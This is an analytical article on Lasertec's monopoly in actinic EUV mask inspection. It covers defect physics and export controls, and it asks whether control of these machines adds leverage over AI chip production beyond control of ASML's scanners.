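# How much leverage does Lasertec's EUV mask inspection monopoly provide over AI chips?

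## What does Lasertec make, and why do EUV masks need it?

Lasertec, a company in Yokohama, Japan, makes inspection machines for the semiconductor industry. It is the only commercial supplier of machines that inspect finished masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography with the same light that prints the chips. Lithography projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer, and the mask, or reticle, is the plate that carries the pattern for one chip layer. EUV lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which can print finer lines in a single exposure than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method, which mostly uses 193 nm light.

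Major chipmakers have used EUV lithography in volume production since 2019, according to Lasertec's *EUV mask-related inspection systems* (2022). The leading processors for training and running large AI models now depend on it. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the commercial EUV scanners, which project the mask's pattern onto the wafer. That makes scanner production the best-known chokepoint in the chip supply chain, meaning a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny access or set conditions on it. Lasertec holds a narrower position a few steps away in the chain, and its importance depends on how EUV masks work.

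### A mask that is also a mirror

Nearly every material, including air and glass, absorbs 13.5 nm light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and steers its light with mirrors instead of lenses. The mask has to be a mirror too. Light strikes it a few degrees off the perpendicular and reflects, except where a dark film absorbs most of it. More mirrors shrink the reflected image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. The scanner prints the same rectangle again and again, moving the wafer each time, until the wafer is full. The next layer of the chip needs a different mask.

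Mask production starts with the substrate, a flat glass plate that barely expands when it warms. The blank maker coats it with about forty pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair roughly 7 nm thick. A single pair reflects very little EUV light, but the pairs are spaced about half a wavelength apart, so their reflections leave in step and add up to around two thirds of the incoming light. The mirror-coated plate is called a mask blank until it has a pattern. The absorber, usually a tantalum compound some tens of nanometres thick, goes on top of the mirror, and a mask shop cuts the circuit pattern into it.

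Defects can arise at each stage, so manufacturers inspect more than once. The blank maker checks the substrate and then the finished mirror. A flaw inside the mirror stack is very hard to repair, but a mask shop that knows exactly where it is can shift the pattern so that absorber covers it. This is why Lasertec (2024) advertised accurate defect coordinates as well as sensitivity when it announced its newest blank inspector.

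After cutting the pattern, the mask shop checks for missing or surplus absorber and for any mirror flaw that the pattern doesn't cover. The chip factory (the fab) inspects the mask again on arrival, because particles can be added by transport or by mounting a pellicle, the thin membrane that keeps dirt off the mask during use. The fab then reinspects the mask periodically for as long as it stays in service.

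### What a one-nanometre bump does

The characteristic flaw of an EUV mask is the phase defect, a tiny bump or pit in the mirror layers that shifts the timing of the reflected wave. A speck on the substrate can cause one by lifting every layer that the blank maker deposits above it. The defect absorbs hardly any light, and its effect comes only from the shift in timing.

Suppose the bump has height *h*. Light that reflects from its top travels a distance *h* less on the way in and *h* less on the way out, a difference of 2*h* compared with light from the flat mirror beside it. One wavelength λ of extra path corresponds to a full cycle of 2π radians, so the shift in phase is

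φ = 2π × 2*h*/λ = 4π*h*/λ.

A bump 1 nm high shifts the phase of reflected 13.5 nm light by 0.93 radians, or about 53 degrees, but shifts the phase of 193 nm light by under 4 degrees.

In a simplified case, half the light reaching a point on the wafer comes from the bump and half from the flat mirror around it. The two halves are out of phase by φ, so the brightness at that point falls to cos²(φ/2) of its normal value. That is 80% at 13.5 nm and 99.9% at 193 nm, where the change would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary noise in an inspection image. A bump of 3.4 nm, a quarter of the EUV wavelength, would cancel the light completely in this case. The effect of a real defect also depends on its width, its slope and the nearby pattern. Chipmakers commonly treat a defect as a concern when it changes the width of a printed feature by 10%, and bumps of a nanometre or two can do that.

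A second difficulty is that longer wavelengths barely penetrate the mirror. DUV light fades quickly in the molybdenum and silicon, so it reflects mostly from the top of the stack, while EUV light reflects from dozens of layers. If the layers deposited over a buried bump gradually smooth it out, the surface can be almost flat while the layers underneath remain bent. A DUV inspection machine then receives almost no signal from a defect that still disturbs the light in the scanner.

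Actinic inspection, which uses the same wavelength as the scanner (13.5 nm for EUV), avoids both problems. It can also inspect a mask through the thin silicon pellicles that the industry first adopted for EUV. These membranes let 13.5 nm light through but block DUV light, so a DUV machine could not inspect a mask with one in place.

*Actinic patterned mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography* (Todoroki, Gondaira and colleagues, 2023) states that actinic inspection is the only method that can detect every type of printable defect, with or without a pellicle. All four authors worked for Lasertec or its American subsidiary. The physics supports their claim for phase defects, but gives less support to the idea that other methods miss most ordinary flaws, such as a missing piece of absorber, because longer wavelengths can often reveal them.

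Building such a machine requires making EUV light on a small scale. Lasertec's URASHIMA light source fires laser pulses at liquid tin in a fast-spinning container, creating a speck of plasma, 90 by 45 micrometres across, that radiates at 13.5 nm. Brightness in a small spot matters more than total power because the machine images a small patch of the mask at a time and excess heat damages the pellicle. Todoroki, Gondaira and colleagues credited the spinning-target principle to another firm, ISTEQ. Lasertec also depends on suppliers. Its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2024), lists light sources and optical parts among the components that the company could not easily replace, and notes that it contracts out much of its manufacturing.

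### One defect, repeated across the wafer

A defect on the mask prints at every exposure, on every wafer, until somebody finds it, whereas a particle that lands on a wafer usually spoils one chip. The loss from a mask defect depends on how many chips share the mask.

A current EUV scanner can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²), called the field, in one exposure. A fatal defect on the mask spoils one chip in four if the field holds four chips, and half of the chips if it holds two. If the field holds a single very large chip, the defect spoils every chip on the wafer, and the yield (the share of chips that work) drops to zero.

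Many AI processors are in the last group or close to it. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, measures 814 mm², about 95% of the field. A mask can fit several copies of a smartphone processor of around 100 mm², so the processor's maker could keep using a flawed mask for a time and discard the bad chips.

A chip can still work with some printed defects. Designers of large processors include spare blocks of circuitry so that faulty blocks can be switched off. A mask defect in a block that has a spare would leave the chip usable, but it would use up the same spare on every copy, leaving fewer spares for the random faults on each wafer. Switching off the faulty part doesn't work for circuitry that has no spare.

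The risk also grows with each layer. If a chip needs twenty EUV masks and each has a 5% chance of carrying an undetected fatal defect, the chance that all twenty are clean is 0.95^20, or about 36%. These figures are illustrative and no fab has published its own, but this compounding is why mask shops and fabs pay for high sensitivity on every mask, even when most masks are good.

Large chips also make inspection harder. The simplest way to find a defect is die-to-die inspection, which compares two copies of the same chip pattern on one mask. A mask that carries one huge chip has no second copy, so the machine has to compute from the design data what the mask should look like and compare the real image with that. This method is called die-to-database inspection. ACTIS, Lasertec's family of actinic machines for patterned masks, does both, and Todoroki, Gondaira and colleagues described the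 database method as essential for single-chip masks.

The next generation of scanners, called high-NA, collects light over a wider range of angles to print finer detail (NA stands for numerical aperture, which measures that range). These scanners shrink the mask image by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other, so a mask area of 104 by 132 mm prints a field of 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², half the present size. A chip as large as the H100 would no longer fit, and its maker would have to join two exposures or split the design into smaller chips. Either way, as the Lasertec engineers pointed out, fabs will need more masks and therefore more inspection.

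### What the monopoly covers

Lasertec's monopoly covers only the machines that inspect EUV masks using 13.5 nm light, which come in two product families. Press accounts tend to overstate the company's position. Fortune (2024) credited it with a near-monopoly on inspection for EUV operations in general and described its tools as a check on finished chips.

| Machine | Released | What it inspects |
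|---|---|---|
| ABICS E120 | April 2017 | EUV mask blanks |
| ACTIS A150 | September 2019 | Patterned EUV masks, with or without pellicle |
| ACTIS A300 | November 2023 | Patterned masks for high-NA and current scanners |
| ABICS E320 | December 2024 | Next-generation EUV mask blanks |
| ACTIS A200HiT | October 2025 | Patterned masks in use at fabs |

Lasertec developed its machine for inspecting EUV mask blanks, the E120, before its machine for patterned masks. According to Lasertec (2017), the E120 came out of a five-year joint programme sponsored by the Japanese government's New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, which began in 2011 at EIDEC, an international consortium in Japan. Lasertec (2019) later announced the A150 as the world's first actinic machine for patterned EUV masks, drawing on its work on blanks and its long experience with DUV mask inspection.

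Lasertec (2023) aimed the A300, a later ACTIS model, at both mask shops and fabs. It has new optics and the URASHIMA source, and its resolution differs between the two directions on the mask because high-NA printing shrinks the pattern by a different amount in each. The A200HiT, another later model, is for fabs alone. Lasertec (2025) says it is three times as fast as the A150 and is used to check masks when they arrive and at intervals afterwards.

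There are other ways to inspect EUV masks, and Lasertec sells machines for some of them. Its MATRICS machines use DUV light to inspect patterned EUV masks that have no pellicle, and its MAGICS machines inspect substrates and blanks. KLA, a larger American rival, also sells machines for EUV masks, none of them actinic. It entered the market for dedicated blank inspection in 2017, the year of the first ABICS, with a line for both optical and EUV blanks (Electronic Design, *KLA-Tencor debuts FlashScan for inspection of optical and EUV reticle blanks*, 2017). A chipmaker cut off from Lasertec would lose 13.5 nm inspection but could still buy any other inspection machines KLA chose to sell it.

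How much that loss would hurt is a separate question from how many firms sell the machine. *Actinic patterned mask die-to-database inspection for High-NA EUV lithography*, by Lasertec engineers (Todoroki, Hanamoto and colleagues, 2024), called ACTIS "essential" for qualifying EUV masks in mask shops and fabs. Lasertec's company profile (2025) was more restrained, claiming only a high market share for its leading-edge mask inspectors, though it described its EUV blank inspectors as the de facto industry standard.

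### Who buys the machines

Three customers accounted for 82.6% of Lasertec's ¥213.5 billion in sales in the year to June 2024, the latest year with an available customer breakdown. According to Lasertec's securities report, TSMC accounted for 31.9%, Intel for 27.7% and Samsung for 23.0%. Samsung's share had been only 11.7% the year before. The machines are so expensive that a single order can shift these shares considerably, and Lasertec warned investors in the report that a few late deliveries could affect a whole year's results.

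Lasertec's *Business Report* (2026) gives sales of ¥230.5 billion for the year to June 2026, down 8.3%, and an operating profit of ¥105.3 billion, about 46% of sales. But new orders more than doubled, from ¥105.2 billion to ¥237.5 billion, which the company attributed to customers' investment in chips for AI. The order backlog was ¥322.9 billion, according to Quartr's *Lasertec Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026), or about 17 months of sales at the past year's rate.

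These totals include DUV mask inspectors, wafer inspection and other products, and Lasertec's published sales categories do not separate out ACTIS, so the monopoly's own revenue cannot be determined from them. Services for machines that customers already own brought in ¥58.6 billion, a quarter of all sales and 36.5% more than the year before.

Mask inspection is a small industry compared with the chip industry that depends on it. The most advanced AI chips are made with EUV masks, which must be inspected, and Lasertec, a Japanese company, sells the only machines that inspect them with the same wavelength of light that EUV scanners use. Governments already keep ASML's EUV scanners out of China. The remaining question is whether controlling Lasertec's machines gives those governments any power over AI chips that controlling the scanners does not.

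## What does controlling mask inspection add to controlling ASML's scanners?

Controlling mask inspection currently adds very little against China. A fab needs EUV masks only if it has an EUV scanner, and ASML has never shipped one to China (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch government stopped licensing such exports in 2019. A Chinese chipmaker that obtained Lasertec's ACTIS inspection tool would have no production masks to inspect with it.

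### How China makes advanced chips without EUV

China's best chips come from DUV scanners, nearly all of them ASML's, and a technique called multi-patterning. A single DUV exposure can't print lines as close together as an advanced chip needs, so the chipmaker divides a dense layer among several masks and exposes the wafer once with each. The lines from one exposure fall between the lines from another. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7 nm chips made this way in 2022. (Labels such as 7 nm and 5 nm name generations of chip technology and no longer measure any particular part of the chip.)

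In *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 paper for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres estimated that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers need two to four DUV exposures each. Fedasiuk and Torres also cited an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%.

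Those two figures may compound. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is, for illustration, 80%, a working SMIC chip would cost 1.45 × 80/20, or 5.8 times as much as TSMC's. If the 40–50% already accounts for defective chips, a working chip would cost only 40–50% more. Either way, SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have been willing to pay the extra cost.

Fedasiuk and Torres expected that China's several hundred DUV scanners could print the 1.6 million logic chips Huawei wants in 2026, but they put China's present output at only 1–2% of the US-led chip industry's capacity.

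Multi-patterning needs more mask inspection than EUV does. If a dozen layers need two to four exposures each, they require 24 to 48 masks instead of 12. But these are DUV masks, which machines that use DUV light can inspect properly. Both KLA and Lasertec sell such machines, so Lasertec's monopoly on 13.5 nm inspection gives no leverage over the advanced chips that China makes today.

Chinese firms are trying to take the DUV route further. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, that planned to build about five immersion DUV scanners in 2026 and twenty in 2027, compared with roughly 130 a year from ASML. (Immersion scanners put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail.) Huawei has talked of 1.4 nm chips. Mass-producing them would contradict the industry consensus that chips at 5 nm and smaller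 require EUV, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). If Huawei succeeded, EUV scanners and EUV mask inspectors would both lose much of their value as chokepoints.

### China's prototype EUV scanner

Control of inspection could matter more if China built its own EUV scanner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips, according to StratNews Global's version of the story, *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. The team had used parts from older ASML machines and was still struggling to match Western suppliers' precision optics. Beijing's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered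 an EUV machine*.

By the summer of 2026 the prototype still hadn't exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. One obstacle is the power of the light source. Each patch of wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a weaker source prints more slowly. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 W, while a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 W. In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15 W source with a claimed 90% of its components made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put that source three to five years from mass production.

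Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV scanner within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China might be announcing progress partly to persuade the United States and its allies to relax their export controls. He said a Chinese DUV scanner had drawn similar attention a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

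These forecasts differ partly because they describe different events. The 2028 target is for working chips from a prototype, which could come years before a scanner reliable enough to make AI processors in volume.

### When a second lock adds delay

Suppose that a chipmaker can't produce EUV chips without both a scanner and an actinic inspection machine. Let *S* be the year in which China has a production scanner and *I* the year in which it has the inspection machine. Production starts at the later of the two dates, so the delay that inspection adds is

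delay = max(0, *I* − *S*).

The dates below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Scanner ready (*S*) | Inspection ready (*I*) | Production starts | Delay added by inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2028 | 2030 | None |
| 2028 | 2031 | 2031 | 3 years |
| 2036 | 2031 | 2036 | None |

Denying China inspection machines is therefore a safeguard in case it builds a scanner early. If Jo's experts are right, China has ten years or more to work out how to inspect masks before it needs to, and the inspection controls probably add nothing. They add most if Beijing meets its own timetable for a scanner but has neglected inspection.

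Uncertainty about the dates makes the insurance worth more than a comparison of best guesses suggests. If the first two rows of the table are equally likely, the average scanner date is 2029 and the average inspection date is mid-2029, only six months later. But inspection adds an average delay of a year and a half, because it adds three years in one case and none in the other, where the inspection date comes before the scanner date.

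China might develop an EUV mask inspection machine before a scanner, or not long after. The two machines share some of their hardest technology, including EUV light sources and mirrors, so progress on one helps with the other. Inspection also needs far less light, so a source too weak for a scanner might be adequate for it. Chinese groups are already researching EUV mask inspection. But a programme that puts its best engineers on the scanner could leave inspection until late.

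The same formula applies to every other essential input. A Chinese EUV fab would also need mask blanks with very few defects and suitable photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer), and production would wait for whichever input came last. If photoresist arrived in 2032, waiting until 2031 for an inspection machine would add no delay.

The calculation changes if actinic inspection is only helpful. A scanner owner can also look for mask defects with a print check, which means exposing a wafer and searching it for repeated errors. Production could then start as soon as the scanner was ready, with lower yield or higher cost until the inspection machine arrived. Let *r* be the share of normal output that the fab could manage in the meantime. The loss, measured in years of normal output, is

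loss = (1 − *r*) × max(0, *I* − *S*).

A fab that gets a scanner in 2028 and inspection in 2031 loses three years' output if *r* is zero, but only 0.9 years' output if *r* is 70%. SMIC's record with DUV suggests that a state-backed Chinese chipmaker would start production at a value of *r* too low for TSMC. Very large AI chips are the exception, because one undetected fatal defect on the mask can spoil every chip on the wafer.

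Blocking ACTIS sales to China costs the allies almost nothing while China has no EUV scanners, because Lasertec loses no sales to Chinese EUV fabs. The control may also provide a warning. Few buyers without access to an EUV scanner have any use for an ACTIS, so a Chinese attempt to acquire one would suggest that China's scanner programme was making progress.

### Conditions on the chipmakers that own scanners

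TSMC, Samsung and Intel already own EUV scanners and buy from Lasertec. A government that wanted to influence most of the world's AI chips would have to attach conditions to machines these companies already depend on.

Researchers in compute governance, the study of how governments might steer AI by controlling its hardware, have focused far more on ASML than on Lasertec. One proposal is that European regulators should let ASML service only those foundries (fabs that make chips for other companies) that allow only compliant AI companies to use their chips. Supporters argue that an AI company couldn't escape the rules by moving to a more permissive country, since its chips would still come from a foundry that ASML services. Sceptics reply that the Dutch government, not the EU, issues export licences, that the US increasingly applies its own rules to European machines, and that ASML might threaten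 to relocate.

In a version built on Lasertec, the Japanese government would have to set the terms. TSMC would have to accept them and pass them on to chip designers such as Nvidia, which would pass them on to cloud companies and AI developers. Most of that chain is the same as in the ASML proposal and would be just as hard to enforce. The two proposals differ in what happens to a foundry that refuses the terms.

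A foundry that loses its EUV scanners stops making EUV chips the same day, because every wafer has to pass through one. If it loses its ACTIS machines, it can keep printing with masks it has already inspected. Problems would build up gradually as particles settled on those masks and customers brought in new designs that needed new masks. The foundry would have time to negotiate, buy other inspection machines from KLA and expand its use of print checks. This makes Lasertec a weaker enforcer than ASML, even if its machines turn out to be very hard to replace in the long run.

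Lasertec also depends on its customers, since TSMC, Intel and Samsung provide most of its revenue. A refusal limited to ACTIS would put only part of that revenue at risk, but a dispute with even one of the three would hurt the company.

How soon a cutoff would hurt chipmakers depends on whether Lasertec stopped selling new machines or stopped servicing existing ones. Because Lasertec has a long order backlog, halting new sales could disrupt the fabs that its customers plan to equip over the next year or two, but not the ones they run today. AI chips might not suffer first, because a foundry short of inspection time would probably reserve it for its most valuable masks, which currently include those for AI processors.

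Withdrawing service would affect current production. Service for chipmaking tools includes repairs, software updates and training, according to Faisal (2026) in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*. ASML's DUV scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute paper, and ASML often does the work at the customer's fab. ACTIS machines might need maintenance more or less often, but Lasertec's growing service revenue suggests that customers rely on the company to keep its machines running.

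The closest evidence on how a service ban might turn out is the debate over China's DUV scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres favour a ban because China could otherwise keep its existing fleet running indefinitely. @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous lithography engineer with thirty years in the industry, argued in *Lithography War* that a ban would backfire because Chinese toolmakers would then be free to service an estimated 350 immersion scanners, take them apart and collect the operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs. Chinese fabs have already begun to use third-party engineers and grey-market parts on older ASML machines, Tom's Hardware reported, so a ban would not leave them helpless.

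TSMC and Intel would have less reason than Chinese firms to copy a Lasertec machine, but they could pay KLA to develop a competing one. Even a threat that Lasertec never carried out might persuade them to do so.

### Who can refuse a shipment

Legal control over Lasertec's exports rests first with Japan. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on keeping advanced chipmaking equipment from China. Extending it from scanners to other EUV equipment was the easiest part to agree, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, since the Dutch had already stopped licensing the scanners. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

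Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published new export rules on 23 May 2023, effective 23 July. They require licences for equipment that uses certain technologies or exceeds certain performance thresholds, according to the official documents translated in CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Of the 23 new items, 11 concern deposition, four lithography, three cleaning, three etching, one annealing and one inspection, according to the International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China*, citing DigiTimes, lists EUV mask testers among the 23 items and Lasertec among the affected companies, so the single inspection item is very probably EUV mask inspection.

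According to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*, exporters need METI's approval for listed items even when the buyer is in a friendly country, but the application is simpler for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan therefore already has a licensing process that covers sales to Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Using it to impose rules on AI developers would go far beyond its stated purpose of protecting international peace and security. Japan also has its own chip industry to consider, including Rapidus, a new, state-subsidised company that aims to make 2 nm chips and will need EUV masks.

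Japan's controls weaken once a machine leaves the country. Japan doesn't generally restrict re-exports, and METI relies on exporters to report them voluntarily, with no legal power to punish those that don't. This gap is probably less serious for ACTIS than for smaller equipment, because Lasertec sells the machines to very few customers and a diverted machine would be hard to run without Lasertec's help.

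The United States can restrict exports of some foreign machines through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. The rule can apply to ASML's scanners because Cymer, in California, makes light sources for them. Whether it could apply to Lasertec's ACTIS depends on how much American technology the machine contains, and that amount is unclear.

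US controls on chipmaking equipment have not changed substantially since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Congress is now trying to tighten them itself through the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, which would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent restrictions. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill.

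The Dutch foreign ministry told Politico that such extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reported. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster.

In early December, the bill was close to being added to the annual US defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators had softened the section on servicing. ASML and others would need US permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas earlier versions would have banned such servicing outright. Congress had not yet released the final text.

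Lasertec hardly features in the debate over the MATCH Act. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's primary targets. The bill would change little for EUV mask inspection machines, because Japan already requires a licence to export them and China has no EUV scanners. It could have more effect on the DUV inspection machines that Chinese fabs can use now. The bill's original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026) sought allied controls on exporting "all applicable items" to certain Chinese facilities and servicing them there, with a policy of denying licences. If the final law keeps that language and it covers mask inspection, Lasertec's DUV machines, which have competitors, would give the allies more immediate leverage over China than its EUV monopoly does.

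## Can a chipmaker produce EUV chips without Lasertec's machines?

Yes, Samsung began producing 7 nm chips with EUV lithography in October 2018 (Tallis and Shilov, *Samsung Starts Mass Production of Chips Using Its 7nm EUV Process Tech*, 2018). Lasertec released the first ACTIS eleven months later. Samsung said it caught defects early with "a unique mask inspection tool" of its own. This may have been the microscope its engineers had built, which examined suspect spots on a mask with 13.5 nm light. At the time, nobody could buy a machine that scanned a whole patterned mask at that wavelength.

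DUV machines still did much of the EUV mask inspection after ACTIS arrived. Huang, Wang and Lai (2023) wrote in *A new 193nm inspection tool for N3 EUV mask inspection* that TSMC's engineers had used them in EUV mask production "for many years". Min, Sung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography* that DUV machines had so far done most EUV mask inspection. Lasertec staff wrote that paper with engineers from a chipmaker, probably Samsung.

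These precedents don't establish whether chipmakers could make today's AI processors without ACTIS, because Samsung used EUV for only some layers of its 7 nm chips and mask patterns have shrunk since. A chipmaker without ACTIS would have to inspect its masks with DUV light and electron beams, and check wafers printed from them.

### DUV inspection

A DUV machine shines light on the mask, usually at 193 nm, and records the reflection. The lines on an advanced EUV mask are so narrow compared with that wavelength that they blur together. The machine can still find a defect by comparing two places that should look identical, because a missing piece of absorber slightly changes the brightness of the blur. This works as long as the change exceeds the noise, so better optics and software can improve DUV inspection without changing the wavelength.

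Lasertec published figures for both kinds of machine when it introduced ACTIS. In 2019, Miyai, Kohyama and colleagues reported in *Actinic patterned mask defect inspection for EUV lithography* that the company's DUV machine of the time could detect absorber defects of 40 nm on masks for 7 nm chips, while the ACTIS A150 detected defects smaller than 20 nm. In their simulations of a mask with 80 nm contact holes, an absorber bulge of 17 nm or a gap of 24 nm changed the printed feature by 10%, the usual threshold for concern. A machine limited to 40 nm would therefore miss some defects that reach this threshold.

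Intel's experience supports Lasertec's claim. *EUV mask infrastructure and actinic pattern mask inspection* (Liang, Tezuka and colleagues, 2020) describes inspections of real 7 nm and 5 nm masks at Intel's mask shop, where the actinic machine found defects that DUV and electron-beam machines could not.

DUV machines have improved since. Huang and colleagues presented a newer one as a cheaper option than either the existing DUV machines or actinic inspection. In their tests on TSMC's 3 nm masks, it detected every printable "defect of interest" when it compared two copies of a chip. Engineers choose which defects are of interest, so the result doesn't show that the machine would find every defect that prints.

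The machine in that test was Lasertec's MATRICS X9ULTRA, which Lasertec (2022) had launched for masks without pellicles at 3 nm and beyond. Lasertec (2023) announced that its chairman, Haruhiko Kusunose, had won an industry prize for making EUV mask inspection possible with 193 nm light. Lasertec calls actinic inspection essential, but it also sells one of the better substitutes, so a chipmaker that lost access to all of Lasertec's products would lose the X9ULTRA too.

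Without Lasertec, KLA would be the main supplier. KLA offers fabs its Teron SL670e for 7 nm and 5 nm logic chips and the SL670e XP for 5 nm and 3 nm, and it has since added an XP2. It sells the Teron 640e series to mask shops. Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Realize 193nm inspection for EUV mask* that the third generation of the 640e series met production requirements, using machine learning and tighter focus control. They didn't name the chip generation, and they listed resolution limits as a problem still to overcome. One co-author, Vincent C. W. Wen, also worked on TSMC's mask inspection research, so the result probably reflects more than KLA's own trials.

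All these figures come from suppliers or their customers. A neutral laboratory running Teron and ACTIS on the same masks would provide much better evidence.

Phase defects remain the clearest gap in DUV inspection. In a comparison by Miyai and colleagues, a phase defect 200 nm wide and 2 nm high showed up plainly in the ACTIS image but not in the DUV image. Inspecting mask blanks before they are patterned catches many such defects. By 2019, every supplier of EUV mask blanks used Lasertec's actinic blank inspector, which took 45 minutes per blank. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Searching For EUV Mask Defects*, Naoya Hayashi of the mask maker Dai Nippon Printing said that only actinic inspection could catch phase defects, but the magazine reported that blank makers had cut defects per blank from hundreds to single digits. Mask shops can often cover the remaining few with absorber.

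Blank makers own those blank inspectors, so this protection would remain if Lasertec refused to sell ACTIS to a chipmaker. The chipmaker would, however, lose the final check that the absorber covers the defect. That check still matters. *EUV Reticles at the Inflection Point*, a 2026 conference abstract by Sayan, Rodriguez and other Intel mask engineers, lists phase defects among their current challenges.

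### Electron-beam inspection

An electron-beam machine scans a fine beam across the mask and builds an image from the electrons that come back. It resolves much smaller features than DUV light can. But the returning electrons come from close to the surface, so the machine can miss a phase defect buried in the mirror layers.

Speed is the larger obstacle. The pattern on an EUV mask can cover 104 by 132 mm. If each pixel is 20 nm wide, a full scan needs about 34 trillion pixels. At an illustrative rate of 100 million pixels a second, a single beam would take 95 hours, and ten beams sharing the work perfectly would take nearly ten hours.

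KLA has built a machine with several electron columns working in parallel. *Multi-column e-beam inspection system for advanced EUV reticles* (Rohilla, Aupperle and colleagues, 2023) reports that KLA had shipped several of these machines to leading mask shops for layers that other machines handled poorly. It claims the machine is fast enough for volume production, but its summary doesn't give the hours per mask. An expert panel in Semiconductor Engineering's *Curvilinear Masks Push The Limits Of Inspection And Metrology* was more cautious. One panellist explained that a mask writer only has to send electrons into the mask, whereas an inspection machine must also match returning electrons to the beams they came from.

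Electron beams therefore suit a mask shop that needs a very sensitive check of a few critical masks, but are a poor fit for a fab that has to recheck hundreds of masks in use.

### Print checks

A print check uses the scanner's own 13.5 nm light, so it can reveal phase defects and particles under a pellicle. They show up as errors at the same position in every field on the wafer. Any chipmaker that can print EUV wafers therefore already has a slow, indirect form of actinic inspection.

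The printed errors are hard to find because they are tiny and the wafer has random faults of its own. *EUV reticle print verification with advanced broadband optical wafer inspection and e-Beam* (Sanapala, Cross and colleagues, 2017) describes a test by KLA and imec, a Belgian research institute. They used a mask with deliberate defects of known design, printed it in two kinds of photoresist, and inspected the wafers with KLA's optical machine. One resist gave good results, but with the other, a metal-oxide resist, the signal from a 38 nm printed defect was only 1.2 times the noise.

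Replacing the layer beneath that resist with 90 nm of oxide raised the ratio to 4.2 and increased the share of defects found by up to nine times. The machine found 50 unplanned repeating defects, up from 29. A fab can use such a layer on test wafers but usually can't change the layers of a real product, so a sensitive print check takes scanner time away from wafers the fab could sell.

Some mask defects don't print in every field. Suppose a defect prints in 10% of fields, and the software counts it as a repeat only after finding it in at least two. Even with perfect detection, checking nine fields gives only a 23% chance of finding the repeat. Checking sixty, roughly the number on a whole wafer, raises the chance to 99%. Sanapala and colleagues likewise concluded that the machine has to inspect the full wafer.

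Judging a potential defect by printing wafers takes almost three days, according to *Realizing EUV photomask defectivity qualification by actinic mask review system* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2023). TSMC's alternative was an actinic review system that examines more than 80 suspect sites an hour. A review system looks closely at places another machine has already flagged, so it can't replace a full scan. The optics company Zeiss sells a review system called AIMS, so a chipmaker cut off from Lasertec could still examine suspect sites with 13.5 nm light.

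| Method | Finds phase defects? | Works through a silicon pellicle? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV inspection | Mostly not | No | Limited resolution |
| Electron beam | Mostly not | No | Slow over a whole mask |
| Print check | Yes, if the printed error is large enough to detect | Yes | Uses scanner time and wafers |
| ACTIS | Yes | Yes | High cost, one supplier |

### Pellicles and single-chip masks

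A pellicle makes DUV inspection much more awkward. The silicon membranes let through visible light as well as EUV, but Miyai and colleagues estimated that visible wavelengths were too long to reveal every defect that could kill a chip. Bryan Kasprowicz of the mask maker Photronics explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Experts at the Table* that ASML originally made its EUV pellicle removable for this reason. Without an actinic machine, the fab had to take the pellicle off, clean the mask, inspect it with DUV and put the pellicle back. Each cycle takes the mask out of production and risks adding new particles.

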